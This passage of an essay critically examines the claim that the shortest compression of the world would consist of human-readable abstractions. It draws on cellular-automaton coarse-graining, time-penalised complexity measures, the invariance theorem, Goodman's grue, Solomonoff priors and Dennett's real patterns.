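The critic proposed a definition of "chunk" meant to exclude small and chaotic programs. A part of a program counts as a chunk if it is much simpler than the whole and lets a fixed method prove important facts about the program much faster than running the program would. The method must not depend on creative insight or a painstaking search for a proof.

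One test case is a chess program that examines every possible line of play. Its basic step is to list the legal moves in a position and then examine the position after each. If every position has 30 legal moves and the program looks eight moves ahead, it must reach 30^8 final positions, or about 656 billion. Anyone who understands the basic step can prove this in one line, without running the program. The critic contrasts this program with the rules of a random Turing machine, about which generic proof methods might establish nothing important.

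The chess example works because the critic chose running time as the important fact. A chess player would care more about which side wins, and the basic step gives no quick way to prove that. So whether the basic step is a chunk depends on what someone wants to know.

The critic's other example is organs. The concept is useful because anyone who knows what organs are can predict that a deep stab will probably kill an animal, since it will probably hit one. How useful it is depends on the purpose. Organs matter to a surgeon or a hunter, but someone who wants to know how much the animal weighs can ignore them.

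The critic suggested making importance less arbitrary by picking a variable, such as a particular person, and measuring how much every other variable helps to prove things about it. Cells, organs, democracy and social norms would score well, but single atoms would not. Somebody would still have to pick the variable and decide which facts about it count. Ruthenis wanted to extract a structure that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, and this definition would partly depend on them.

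A program can also be easy to understand but hard to prove things about. Aaronson reports that a programmer has apparently built a 27-state machine that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The procedure is simple, but the most important fact about the machine, whether it ever halts, depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since 1742. The five-state machine has the opposite problem. Its arithmetic rule helps people prove things about it but is not much simpler than a 44-bit table, so the definition would exclude the best explanation available.

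### Simple laws at a larger scale

Wolfram argued that many systems are what he called computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to carry out a million steps or an equally long computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* whether such systems might still be predictable to someone who ignores fine detail.

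They studied the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are all the rules of the same form as the traffic rule on the circular road (rule 184). They grouped the cells into blocks of N and assigned every possible block a coarse symbol, with several different blocks sharing each symbol. They then ran the original rule for N steps on every combination of three neighbouring blocks. If combinations with the same coarse symbols always lead to the same coarse result, the symbols obey a rule of their own. Converting the row to symbols and applying this coarse rule once then gives exactly the same answer as running the original rule for N steps and converting afterwards.

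In rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. The pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with a coarse symbol, 1 for 111 and 0 for everything else. The coarse symbols follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1.

Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row. If the leftmost of the three came from 100, the second would have to come from 001, and the third would then come from 010 or 011, which both give 0. If the leftmost came from 001, the second would already have to come from 010 or 011. So every run of three or more 1s loses a cell from each end at every step, and no new run of three ever forms. A fixed method that checks only the 32 possible patterns of five cells can therefore prove a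 simple law about a rule that looks unpredictable.

However, the law covers very little of what happens. In a random row of 1,000 cells, the longest run of 1s is usually about nine or ten. After about five steps, no runs of three are left and the coarse picture is blank, but the underlying cells keep changing in complicated ways.

In total, Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. These include rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can and is therefore irreducible. One coarse version of rule 110 assigns the symbol 1 to the block 01010 and 0 to every other block of five cells. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every symbol is 0 after one step. This prediction is correct, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. Less trivial coarse versions of rule 110 are more complicated. With blocks of seven cells, for example, they need six symbols.

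The search failed for 16 rules: numbers 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 exchanged. Wolfram used rule 30 to generate pseudorandom numbers, so its failure here fits the critic's view. But Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether the failures reflected something deep or just a lack of computing power. Blocks of five cells have 32 possible patterns, so there are already 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign one of two symbols to each pattern. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that rules for large enough blocks tend to be very simple, and that the chance of finding a coarse version approaches certainty as the blocks grow.

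This is decent evidence for premise 2, that a world with complicated low-level behaviour can still have simple high-level laws. It doesn't support premise 3, because an elementary rule takes only eight bits and no coarse law makes it shorter. The choice of symbols raises the critic's problem about importance again. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that some of the discarded detail affects the later behaviour of the original cells. That detail is redundant only relative to a particular coarse description, which makes "redundant" a subjective term.

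### Charging for computing time

K ignores running time, but a measure that penalised slow programs might favour a description that used jams or organs as shortcuts. The simplest penalty is a hard limit, which counts only programs that print the data within t steps. According to Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, this time-limited length can exceed K by almost the length of the data. So a limit can completely change which description is shortest.

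Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, has no cut-off but charges for every doubling of the running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t : program p prints x in t steps }

The penalty for running time is small. Any program that prints the million-digit record of the circular road needs at least a million steps, which adds about 20 bits. A program that simulates every car might take ten steps per cell, or ten million in total, which adds about 23 bits. A faster program that used the concept of a jam could therefore save only about three bits, far fewer than it would take to define "jam". Even a simulation of 10^120 steps would add only about 400 bits.

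Time matters more when the data skip over long stretches of history. Suppose the data contain only the first row of the road and the row a million steps later, and that there are more cars than gaps. Within 500 steps, every gap has a car on both sides. From then on, the whole pattern moves back one cell per step and returns to its starting position every 1,000 steps. The row after a million steps is therefore the same as the row after 1,000, and a program that simulates only 1,000 steps prints it a thousand times faster. People would explain this shortcut by the way jams drift backwards, but the fast program doesn't contain that explanation, because it differs from the slow one only in the number of steps it simulates.

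Penalizing running time also doesn't exclude every small, chaotic program. Under Kt, the five-state machine's 47 million steps add only about 25 bits, and pseudorandom generators are both short and fast. Finding the generator and seed from the digits alone is slow, but neither Kt nor a hard limit on running time counts the time spent on that search.

Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most a few bits longer than the shortest such program. A record of coin tosses is shallow because a program can just copy it out, and a repeated 01 is shallow too. A string is deep only if every nearly shortest program for it runs for a long time, so depth can identify data that seem to result from a long process. But depth ranks data rather than descriptions of the same data, so it can't by itself give a reason to prefer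 a description with organs in it.

Epiplexity, a measure from 2026, comes closer to what Ruthenis needs. It is defined using only models that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit. The best of these minimises the length of the model plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. Epiplexity is the length of that model, and the remaining bits count as random. It is like the minimal sufficient statistic with a time limit. If a generator's seed is random, its output counts as almost pure noise, because no fast model can do much better than guessing.

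The time limit could also bring jams or the swirls in a cup of coffee back into the model, because a model without time to simulate everything from the beginning may do better by learning how the larger patterns behave. A weaker form of premise 3 would then hold, in which the best description *for a learner with limited time* contains higher-level structure. But somebody has to choose the limit, and the structure needn't be readable. The best model within a given limit might be a neural network with millions of parameters, which belongs to the critic's large and chaotic class.

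Hirahara and Nanashima prove that an efficient way to approximate time-limited description lengths would yield an efficient general predictor. For any sequence that an efficient program generates, its predictions would be nearly as good as possible in almost all rounds, and the number of observations it needs would grow in proportion to that program's length. The predictor weighs possible programs, whether or not they have parts that a person could understand.

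### How complex a good predictor must be

The theorem that a commenter cited against Ruthenis comes from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor here is a program that reads the digits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits.

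For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p always gets wrong. A program slightly longer than p can generate it by running p to predict each digit and then printing the opposite, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n bits, this sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits, and p must be nearly as complex. Legg notes that the same argument works for complexity measures that penalize running time.

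The theorem applies only to predictors that can handle *every* sequence up to some complexity, including ones designed to defeat them. A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. Legg gives the example of a program that always guesses 0, which can learn a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and then continues with 0s forever. Another commenter mistakenly took the theorem to mean that a learner can predict a complex sequence only by being equally complex. Ruthenis answered the theorem as he answered the point about uncomputability, saying that he needs to handle only objects with a particular structure.

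His main reply, that Wikipedia is complex but easy to navigate, is fair, because the theorem gives a minimum size and doesn't restrict how the contents are arranged. But a complex predictor could be very different from Wikipedia. Legg describes one that comes close to the minimum size. It stores a single number of roughly n bits, the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. It runs all programs of up to that length until this many have printed enough digits, finds one that agrees with the data so far, and copies its next digit. The procedure takes only a few lines to explain, so nearly all the predictor's complexity is in the stored number. It would be far too slow to use, but it shows that a powerful predictor can be large without containing any knowledge that a person could look up.

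### Rewarding modularity directly

If neither brevity nor speed guarantees readable parts, a compressor could reward readability explicitly. One researcher has tried to design such a method, called modular induction, to produce a world-model whose parts combine into larger parts and correspond to human concepts where possible. All the attempts so far concern motionless worlds.

The simplest version compresses stable patterns in the Game of Life. It stores each repeated pattern once as a prototype, allows prototypes to contain smaller ones, and chooses the arrangement that gives the smallest file. This might well find the common shapes that hobbyists have named. But it needs exact copies, so it wouldn't work for oak trees, because no two have the same arrangement of atoms.

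To allow for variation, the researcher next tried storing a prototype P for each concept and then describing each instance I₁, I₂, … by how it differs from P. Ignoring some bookkeeping, this costs

K(P) + K(I₁|P) + K(I₂|P) + …

The method failed because the shortest solution was to make the entire world a single prototype with a single instance. One large program can share code between all its parts, so dividing it into separate concepts can only add length. This is a problem for one commenter's prediction that the shortest program for the world would be roughly modular because anything else would waste space. Reusing code saves space, but keeping clean boundaries between the parts can use some of it up again.

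The latest version therefore limits the size of each part. It describes the world with a series of functions that can each call earlier ones, and each function may add at most θ bits of new code. The researcher compares this limit to human working memory. People understand how an aeroplane flies in terms of lift and control surfaces, rather than by following the air over the whole plane at once.

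Even this limit on code has a loophole, because one function, or several working together, could act as an interpreter for a programming language. The entire world could then be supplied as a single long input, which the limit doesn't cover. Limiting the inputs as well might make some worlds impossible to describe, since they may contain complicated parts that can't be split into independent pieces. The researcher considers the problem unsolved and suspects that the answer may be to discard uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything.

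A limit on size also doesn't guarantee that the description will contain useful concepts. If θ were 1,000 bits, the whole simulation of the circular road would fit in one function, with the first row as its input, and nothing in the method would require another function for jams.

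## Measuring length in a human language, and the charge of circularity

The comparison between the five-state machine's 44-bit table and the 248-bit Python loop that explains it mixed two languages. Deciding which of two descriptions is shorter requires a reference language, and Ruthenis deliberately chooses one that people can read, such as Python. The critic who wrote the long reply called Ruthenis's argument partly a tautology because this choice builds human abstractions into the measure.

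The natural defence against the charge of circularity is a theorem that limits how much the choice of language can change the length of the shortest description. This defence works much better for claims about a description's total length than for claims about its parts.

### What a change of language can alter

Let K₁(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in one general-purpose language, and K₂(x) the length in another. Suppose that an interpreter for the second language, written in the first, takes c bits. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program in the second language gives a program for x in the first language, so

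K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c.

The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter of c′ bits. This gives the invariance theorem: the two lengths differ by at most the larger of c and c′, neither of which depends on x.

Suppose the larger constant is 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, and the shortest description of some data takes 10^12 bits. Changing the language then changes the total by at most 0.01%. But if the definition of one concept takes 10^3 bits, the constant is 100,000 times as long as the definition, and the theorem barely constrains how long that definition would be in another language. 10^8 bits is a high estimate. Programmers have written interpreters for small versions of the language Lisp in about a hundred lines of Python, which at 40 characters a line is 32,000 bits, but this is still 32 times the length of the definition.

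The choice between two nearly equal ways of dividing up a description is just as exposed. The three records that share 60 digits are an example. Let S stand for the shared digits and A, B and C for the 40 other digits of each record. One Python program stores the shared block separately:

`s="S";print(s+"A",s+"B",s+"C")`

The other stores the first record whole and copies from it:

`r="SA";print(r,r[:60]+"B",r[:60]+"C")`

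Leaving out the digits themselves, the first program has 26 characters and the second has 33, so the description with a separate block is slightly shorter in Python. The usual compression method for ZIP files replaces a repeated passage with an instruction to go back a certain distance and copy a certain number of characters, and it cannot name a passage. The shortest description in such a language copies from the first record. The two languages need about the same amount of space overall, but only Python's shortest description lists the shared block as a separate item.

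Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that the phrase "up to a constant" can mislead, because it matters whether the language or the data is chosen first. If we fix two languages in advance, the number of bits per digit becomes the same in both as the data get longer. But choosing the language after the data lets us give the data almost any complexity.

Such a language is easy to construct. For example, the program 0 could print a record of a million coin tosses, and any program that starts with 1 could run whatever follows as ordinary Python. The record would then have a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of everything else would be at most one bit higher than in Python. The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter for this language written in Python would have to contain the million tosses.

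One safeguard is to choose the language before seeing the data. Ruthenis does this by using Python, whose designers knew nothing about the dataset he wants to compress. That rules out a built-in command that prints the whole dataset, but a language can still favour odd concepts in subtler ways.

### Grue and the predicate F

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described one such way in 1955. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But a person who expects all emeralds to be grue expects those first examined in 2100 or later to be blue.

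Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a speaker starts with. An English speaker can call "grue" more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before 2100 and green otherwise) would have to define "green" as grue if observed before 2100 and bleen otherwise, which also mentions a date.

The same thing happens with programs. In Python, `while 1:print(0)` prints zeros for ever and takes 16 characters. This program prints ten zeros and then ones for ever, and it takes 30 characters, counting the line break:

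```
i=0
while 1:print(+(i>9));i+=1
```

In a version of Python whose print command swaps 0 and 1 after the first ten digits, the 16-character program prints ten zeros and then ones, while the 30-character program prints zeros for ever. An interpreter for either language written in the other only has to undo the swap, so the constants in the invariance theorem are the same both ways and give no reason to prefer ordinary Python. The difference of 14 characters is 112 bits, so someone who has seen ten zeros and gives each program a weight of 2^(−length) would favour another zero by a factor of about 5 × 10^33 in ordinary Python, and a one by the same factor in the modified version.

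David Lewis met a more extreme version of the problem in his theory of laws of nature, on which the laws are the regularities in whichever true system of statements best balances simplicity and strength. In 1983 he pointed out that any theory can be made simple if there is no restriction on its vocabulary. For any theory T, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where T is true and to nothing in other worlds. The single statement "everything is F" is then exactly as strong as T and could hardly be simpler, just as the one-digit program was a very short description of the coin tosses.

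Lewis would count only vocabularies whose basic predicates name perfectly natural properties. These are the properties that make things genuinely alike, and he took his examples, such as mass and charge, from physics. This restriction rules out both F and "grue", but it does little to support the compression claim. In a language whose only basic terms are those of fundamental physics, a definition of "tree" would be enormously long, so using the concept would help a compressor less than it does in Python. Lewis's answer also requires knowing the natural properties before measuring length, while Ruthenis wants the compressor to discover the world's natural divisions.

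Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed in 2009 to give up on a single privileged vocabulary. On their view, someone chooses a set of basic kinds, and the laws are whatever belongs to the best system relative to that choice. Ecologists can then have laws about species and economists can have laws about prices, and neither set competes with the laws of physics. Researchers who measure the complexity of kinship terms make the same sort of choice when they treat "parent" as basic.

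Ruthenis could adopt this view and claim only that the shortest description *in Python* has a readable structure. That would state the claim honestly, and the claim could still be false. But he also says the structure he wants is "objectively privileged", and a result about one language can't establish that.

### The debate over Solomonoff's prior

Philosophers have argued about the same issue in the theory of prediction. Ray Solomonoff's prior gives each string a starting probability by summing 2^(−length) over the programs that produce it. The prior depends on the language in which the programs are written, as the two versions of Python show, although its defenders present it as a universal starting point for learning.

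They usually reply that the choice matters less as data accumulate. Predictions based on two fixed languages almost always converge eventually, though Sterkenburg notes that for any two languages there are some sequences on which they never do. Critics also object that no computer can calculate the prior, and the usual reply is that computers can approximate it.

Sterkenburg cites an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that nobody can rely on both replies at once. As in Legg's proof, any predictor that a computer can run will fail on some sequence that a computer can generate. Two approximations may fail on different sequences, so they may go on disagreeing however much data they are given. The guarantee of eventual agreement therefore applies only to the ideal prior, which nobody can use.

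A similar problem affects Ruthenis's compressor. The invariance theorem covers only the shortest programs, which a limited search may not find. A search in Python might miss a regularity that a search in Lisp would find quickly, and their outputs could then differ by much more than the length of an interpreter. Sterkenburg also points out that any prediction method a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal for *some* choice of language and some limit on computing. Much the same seems true of compressors, so calling a program an approximation to the ideal compressor conveys very little unless we specify the language.

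Some writers have also used Solomonoff's theory to defend Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. The theory's prior favours short programs and provably comes to predict well on data from any computable source, so favouring simplicity seems to help us find the truth. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg argues that this reasoning does not justify the razor. In his view, the apparent preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption that the data come from an effective process, one that a computer could carry out.

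His 2026 chapter gives the mathematical reason. The guarantee of good predictions holds because the prior gives some weight to every source in a very broad class. The same family of priors can also be defined, without reference to program length, as weighted averages over that class with any computable set of positive weights. So the proof relies on the assumption that the source is in the class, not on brevity. *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) goes further and argues that the idea of simplicity as compressibility is itself problematic.

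These arguments don't refute Ruthenis, because he uses brevity for a different purpose, to find structure. But they do suggest a check on his reasoning. If the compressor's output is readable, the cause might be brevity, the world's structure or the choice of Python, and a good argument has to distinguish between these explanations.

Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, openly proposes measuring description length in a language that suits human beings as communicators. He thinks the language would ideally divide nature at its real joints, but we don't know that language, and discovering it is one of the main purposes of inquiry. If we needed it to begin, we would have to have done much of that work already. The choice of language must still be restricted, because in a language where only fairies have short descriptions, fairies would start out far more probable than anything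 else.

He gives two reasons why such a choice might lead to the truth. Human nature may require us to trust it to some degree, and this trust would be justified if a good God who loves the truth created us. Neither reason helps the compression claim much, because even if people are right to begin their inquiries in a human language, it doesn't follow that the world's shortest description will end up in human terms.

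Pruss also draws on Thomas Kuhn's distinction between ordinary science, which works within an established language, and revolutionary science, which creates a new one. A revolutionary theory may be very awkward to state in the old language, which makes it look less plausible than it is. With enough data, a compressor could overcome this. Suppose a new vocabulary takes 100,000 bits to define and saves one bit per observation. After 1,000 observations the old vocabulary still gives the shorter description, but after a million the new one's description is shorter by 900,000 bits. Ruthenis relies on this effect when he argues that starting with Python won't trap the compressor in human ways of thinking.

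### Whether the claim is true by definition

If "made of human-usable abstractions" meant only "written in Python", the charge that the compression claim is a tautology would be correct. The shortest Python program for anything, even a million coin tosses, is written in Python.

But Ruthenis also wants people to understand the output, and many Python programs are very hard to understand. One commenter said that his argument seems to need a language in which *everything* compressible is readable, and doubted that any such language exists. The commenter suggested that Ruthenis might instead be assuming that unreadable programs exist but that compressing our world never requires them. Ruthenis agreed that this was part of his hope. His claim therefore depends partly on what the world is like, so it isn't true by definition.

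It also matters how many human concepts Python contains. The language has 35 reserved words, such as `if`, `while` and `return`, along with numbers, lists and a few dozen built-in functions. None of these represents a tree or a temperature. A compressor would have to build such concepts from arithmetic and loops, and it would do so only if they saved space. If the compressor could use software libraries without counting their length, finding months or chemical elements in its output would be much less impressive. Python's standard library already includes the names of the months, and chemists have written libraries that include the periodic table.

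The shortest description may not use human concepts even if the language has them built in. Suppose the reference language for the circular road had a one-character command that found every traffic jam. The shortest program for the full record would still consist of the first row and the traffic rule, because these generate the record without the command, and adding it would only make the program longer.

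The charge of circularity is strongest when a concept saves about as much space as its definition takes up. If defining a concept in Python takes 1,000 bits and using it saves 900, the shortest description leaves it out. If the language already had a one-character command for the concept, the shortest description would include it. In such cases, the critic would be right that the result reflects the choice of language.

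### When the effect of the language washes out

We can estimate how useful a concept must be before the choice of language stops mattering. Let A be the length of the shortest Python description that contains the concept, and B the length of the shortest one that doesn't. The concept saves s = B − A bits. Now consider another language. Let c be the length in bits of a Python interpreter written in that language, and c′ the length of an interpreter for that language written in Python.

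The other language can use the Python description by adding the Python interpreter, so it has a description with the concept of at most A + c bits. Suppose it also had a description *without* the concept that was shorter than B − c′ bits. Adding the interpreter of c′ bits would turn this into a Python description without the concept that was shorter than B, which is impossible. So in the other language, the concept still saves at least

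s − c − c′

bits. If s is larger than the two interpreters together, the concept belongs in the shortest description in both languages.

Suppose a compressor uses a concept a million times in a large dataset, saving ten bits each time. After subtracting 1,000 bits for the concept's definition, it saves nearly 10^7 bits. If both interpreters take 32,000 bits, the concept easily survives the change of language. If both take 10^8 bits, the concept might still survive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

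The argument assumes that the interpreters don't contain the concept. An interpreter for a language with a built-in command for jams has to include a definition of a jam, so adding that interpreter to a description without the concept would add the concept too. The argument also assumes that we can tell whether a description contains a concept, which requires a test for matching parts, like the one for isomorphic descriptions.

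So the defence works for concepts that save a great deal of space. It doesn't settle whether to store the 60-digit block separately or copy it, because the two Python versions differed by only 7 characters, or 56 bits. It also fails for jams in the full record of the road, where they save nothing or add length. Ruthenis needs many layers of concepts, and some of them, such as the parts of a rare machine, may appear so seldom that they save very little. The defence works best for the most general and widely used concepts.

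More data usually makes the description depend less on the language. If a concept keeps recurring, its saving grows in proportion to the data while the interpreters stay the same length. But a larger dataset also brings in new subjects, each with concepts that occur only a few times, so some of the description will depend on the language however much data there is.

### Python as an entry point

Ruthenis himself expects that Python might be a poor language for describing the world. The compressor would then define a better one in Python and write the world-model in that. He calls the problem of interpreting the result an ontology shift, since the new language might divide the world into quite unfamiliar things. For a new language N, the length of the output would be

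length of the definition of N in Python + length of the model in N.

The compressor chooses N to minimize this sum. On this account, Python gives human readers a place to start when they trace unfamiliar terms back to simpler ones, but it doesn't determine which concepts the model will contain.

This reading largely escapes the charge of circularity. An English textbook of quantum mechanics assumes that its readers know English, but that doesn't make it circular, and learning from it doesn't turn electrons into English concepts. This reading also fits what Ruthenis wrote better than the other two readings do. But it makes his case depend on whether people can follow the route from Python to the new language.

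He gives two arguments that it would be. The first is that the shortest definition of N can't be an opaque mass of numbers like a neural network, because every number in the network adds to the length. Each number does add length, but a long definition can still make the total description shorter if it compresses the data enough. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 1.6 × 10^10 bits. If the data would otherwise take 10^12 bits, including the network shortens the total as long as it saves more than 1.6% of that. A shorter description that does the same job would rule the network out.

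Ruthenis accepts this condition, saying that a network can't be the shortest definition *if* his main idea about the world's abstraction-friendly structure is correct. His argument therefore depends on something very close to premise 3 of the compression claim, that a tidy hierarchy is the shortest description. It shows that the parts of his view are consistent with each other, but it can't persuade someone who doubts that premise.

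His other argument supposes that people could eventually discover the new language by themselves, after years or decades of research. A chain of ideas would then lead from what they know now to the final theory, with each link simple enough for a person to have found. Ruthenis concludes that the compressor would define the language through the simplest chain of this kind.

The researchers' chain exists if the language is humanly discoverable, but there is no obvious reason for the compressor to use that chain. The compressor keeps a step only if it shortens the whole description, and the steps researchers keep because they lead to the next one may not do that. For example, chemistry students often learn that electrons circle the nucleus like planets before they learn a better theory. The early picture may help them, but a description that already contains the better theory doesn't need it.

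The shortest program can leave even correct intermediate steps unnamed. Suppose an expression of n characters appears k times in a Python program. Writing it out each time takes kn characters. Giving it a one-letter name takes n + 3 characters for the definition, including an equals sign and a semicolon, plus k characters for the uses. If the expression appears twice, naming it saves space whenever it has more than five characters. If it appears only once, naming it always adds four characters, however long and confusing the expression is.

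This calculation gives Ruthenis part of what he wants, since the compressor would name ideas that it uses repeatedly. But good explanations also contain names for many ideas that are used only once. A mathematician may split a long proof into five lemmas, each used once, only so that the reader can check one piece before going on. A compressor would merge the five lemmas into one expression. Repetition in the data alone would determine how long the links in its chain were, so they could be too long for a person's working memory.

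The critic also asked why there should be several kinds of readable structure. If the world had only one, and Python were already suited to it, there would be no need for an alien language. If there are several, the one that takes the fewest bits might not be the easiest for people. Ruthenis's answer seems to be that one can get from any of them to any other in small steps. That is plausible for languages people have learned, but it is an assumption about the rest.

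### Cheap definitions and easy ones

Suppose the compressor did define its new language in a few simple steps. Readers might still be unable to understand anything written in that language. Rule 110, the cellular automaton that can carry out any computation, shows why. If l, c and r are the states of a cell and its two neighbours from left to right, this Python expression gives the cell's next state in 16 characters:

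`110>>4*l+2*c+r&1`

Anyone can learn rule 110 in a few minutes by checking its eight cases. In principle, someone could write a complete model of the economy as a starting row of 0s and 1s, and rule 110 would run it. The language's definition would be short and clear, but the model would be an enormous row of digits. A real compressor would not choose rule 110, because programs for it tend to be extremely long. The example only shows that a person can fully understand a language's definition without being able to read programs written in it.

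The genetic code is a natural example. A table with 64 entries gives the meaning of each group of three letters in a gene, either one of 20 standard amino acids or an instruction to stop. A student can learn to use the table in an afternoon, and it stays the same size however many human genes they translate into chains of amino acids. But they can't tell from the chain alone what a protein does in the body. Biologists have spent decades finding that out, one protein or family of proteins at a time.

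Ruthenis also infers from the fixed length of an interpreter that making a program readable would take only a fixed amount of extra computation. But adding an interpreter doesn't make a program easier to read. If the translation has to be a new program with meaningful parts, the invariance theorem doesn't limit the time a computer needs to find it, the length of the 
translation, or the time a person needs to understand it.

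In the comments, Ruthenis suggested that large language models already contain roughly the right structure, so a translator would need a fixed amount of extra work. This is a claim about what those models have learned, so the evidence for it has to come from studying them, not from the fixed length of an interpreter.

His plan to deal with obscure, space-saving tricks raises the charge of circularity again. *Research Agenda* mentions regularization as one possible remedy, which would presumably mean adding a penalty for undesirable features of the output. Penalising tricks could well make the result easier to read, but somebody has to decide what counts as a trick, and the compressor would then minimise length plus a measure of what people dislike. This might be a sensible way to build a useful tool, though readable output would then be weaker evidence that the shortest description of the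 world is readable.

### Comparing several languages

To separate the influence of the language from that of the world, researchers could compress the same data in several very different languages and see whether the same parts appear each time. Python and a close relative would be a poor choice, since they share most of their built-in features. A better set might include Python, a language based entirely on functions, a format that can only copy earlier text, and a deliberately awkward language like the version of Python that swaps its digits. Each would have to exclude libraries of human knowledge.

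The researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as the same part, because otherwise they could find a match for almost anything. They could use the test for matching parts from the discussion of isomorphic descriptions.

For example, the Python and copying-format descriptions of the three records differ on whether the shared block is a separate item, but both have a boundary after the sixtieth digit. Because that boundary recurs, it probably reflects the data. By contrast, if the data were the strings a, b and c, three languages might each store a different pair, so no string would appear in all three descriptions.

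Some agreement would be unsurprising because, by the earlier calculation, any concept that saves more than the combined length of the interpreters must appear in every language, provided the searches find the shortest descriptions. Concepts that save less are more informative. If they also recurred, that would suggest that the structure of the world supports them more strongly than the theorem can guarantee. If they changed with the language, the critic would be right about those concepts, and the researchers could identify them.

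The search methods could produce false agreement. Nobody can compute the shortest description, so every compressor relies on shortcuts, and the same team might build the same shortcuts into all of them. If every compressor looked first for repeated blocks, they might all find repeated blocks even where some other division gave a shorter description. The researchers would have to vary the search methods as well as the languages. They should also include data with no shared structure, such as coin tosses, to check that their test for matching parts doesn't find matches there.

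Human concepts can also enter through the data, even when the language contains none. Ruthenis's example dataset is the Pile, and people wrote almost all of it. A compressor that found "kidney" in the Pile under ten different languages would show that the concept helps compress what people write. Measurements of weather, chemical reactions or animal movements would make a fairer test, though people choose which instruments to build and where to point them.

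## The gap between the world's structure and human concepts

Human concepts could still be hard to specify even if a compressor recovered the world's structure, S, and found the same parts in ten different reference languages. The long reply to *Research Agenda* made this point, though the critic thought Ruthenis was fully aware of it.

Conditional complexity can measure how hard a concept is to specify. If h is a definition of a concept, K(h|S) is the length of the shortest program that produces h from a description of S. For temperature this should be small, because the program only has to pick out a quantity that S already contains. For "cold", as people apply it to metal and wooden spoons, the program must also describe how a hand loses heat and how its nerves respond. The measure is useful only if S leaves out dictionaries and brains, since a program could otherwise look the concept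 up there.

### Several imperfect summaries of one regularity

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), explained how a summary can be full of errors and still capture something real. He printed several copies of a row of black squares, each on a grid of ten rows of ninety dots, with a different amount of random error in each copy. He defined a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has found that description.

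Copying every dot takes 900 bits. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of the errors takes about 420 bits, so describing the squares and then the errors saves a lot of space. If a quarter are wrong, the list takes about 730 bits, and describing the squares still saves some space. Once each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the list takes 900 bits, so describing the squares saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

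Dennett added that two people can see different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that both can make money by betting on what they see. Suppose mushrooms come up in a wood exactly when at least two of three conditions hold: the soil is damp, the night was warm, and the sky is overcast. Each condition holds on half of all mornings, independently of the others. One villager predicts mushrooms from the soil and another from the warmth. Each is right on three mornings out of four, although they disagree half the time. A record of either the soil or the warmth reduces the information needed to record the mushrooms from one bit per morning to about 0.81.

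S is the rule about two conditions out of three. Both villagers' ideas of a good mushroom morning work because of S, but neither idea is S itself. The gap is tiny here, since picking one condition out of three takes less than two bits. It can be much larger when the choice depends on something complicated about the people who make it.

### What people add

Some human concepts depend partly on human senses. The eye has three types of cone, so it reduces the whole spectrum of a light to three numbers. A sodium street lamp emits almost a single wavelength and looks yellow. A screen that emits a mixture of red and green light can look the same yellow, because the eye reduces both lights to the same three numbers. A physicist with a spectrometer would put the two lights in different categories.

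Working memory also limits which summaries people can use. Wentworth counts the DNA that trees of one kind share as a natural abstraction, because it helps to predict trees in distant places. But an oak's genome has roughly 750 million letters, too many to hold in working memory. People instead use the concept "oak", which points to the genome without containing it. They can then learn more about whatever the concept points to. When botanists found that wood consists of cells, they kept using the concept "tree" for the same things.

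Values affect concepts like "weed". A poppy in a wheat field is a weed if the farmer doesn't want it there, which no measurement of the poppy can determine. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post connected values with limited memory. The best lossless compression of some data keeps everything, so it doesn't depend on what anyone cares about, but the best lossy compression depends on which errors matter to people. Ruthenis can say that his structure is independent of human purposes because he asks for a lossless description, but people have to use lossy ones, which is awkward for the compression claim.

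People also create concepts like the metre so that they can understand each other. Distance is part of the world's structure, but any convenient length could have been the unit if everyone used it. The official definition relies on two whole numbers, one for the speed of light and one for a frequency of the caesium atom, which together take 63 bits to write down. The metre therefore takes few bits to specify given S, though nobody could deduce it from S. Conventions can also become part of the world. Once factories everywhere make bolts in whole millimetres, the millimetre helps predict the size of a bolt on another continent. Wentworth agrees that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural in this way if enough influential agents use it.

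### Words for relatives

If human categories result from compression under these constraints, they should look like efficient codes. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier tested this in 2012 on words for relatives. They expected languages to balance simplicity, which makes the words easy to learn, against informativeness, which lets a listener work out who the speaker means.

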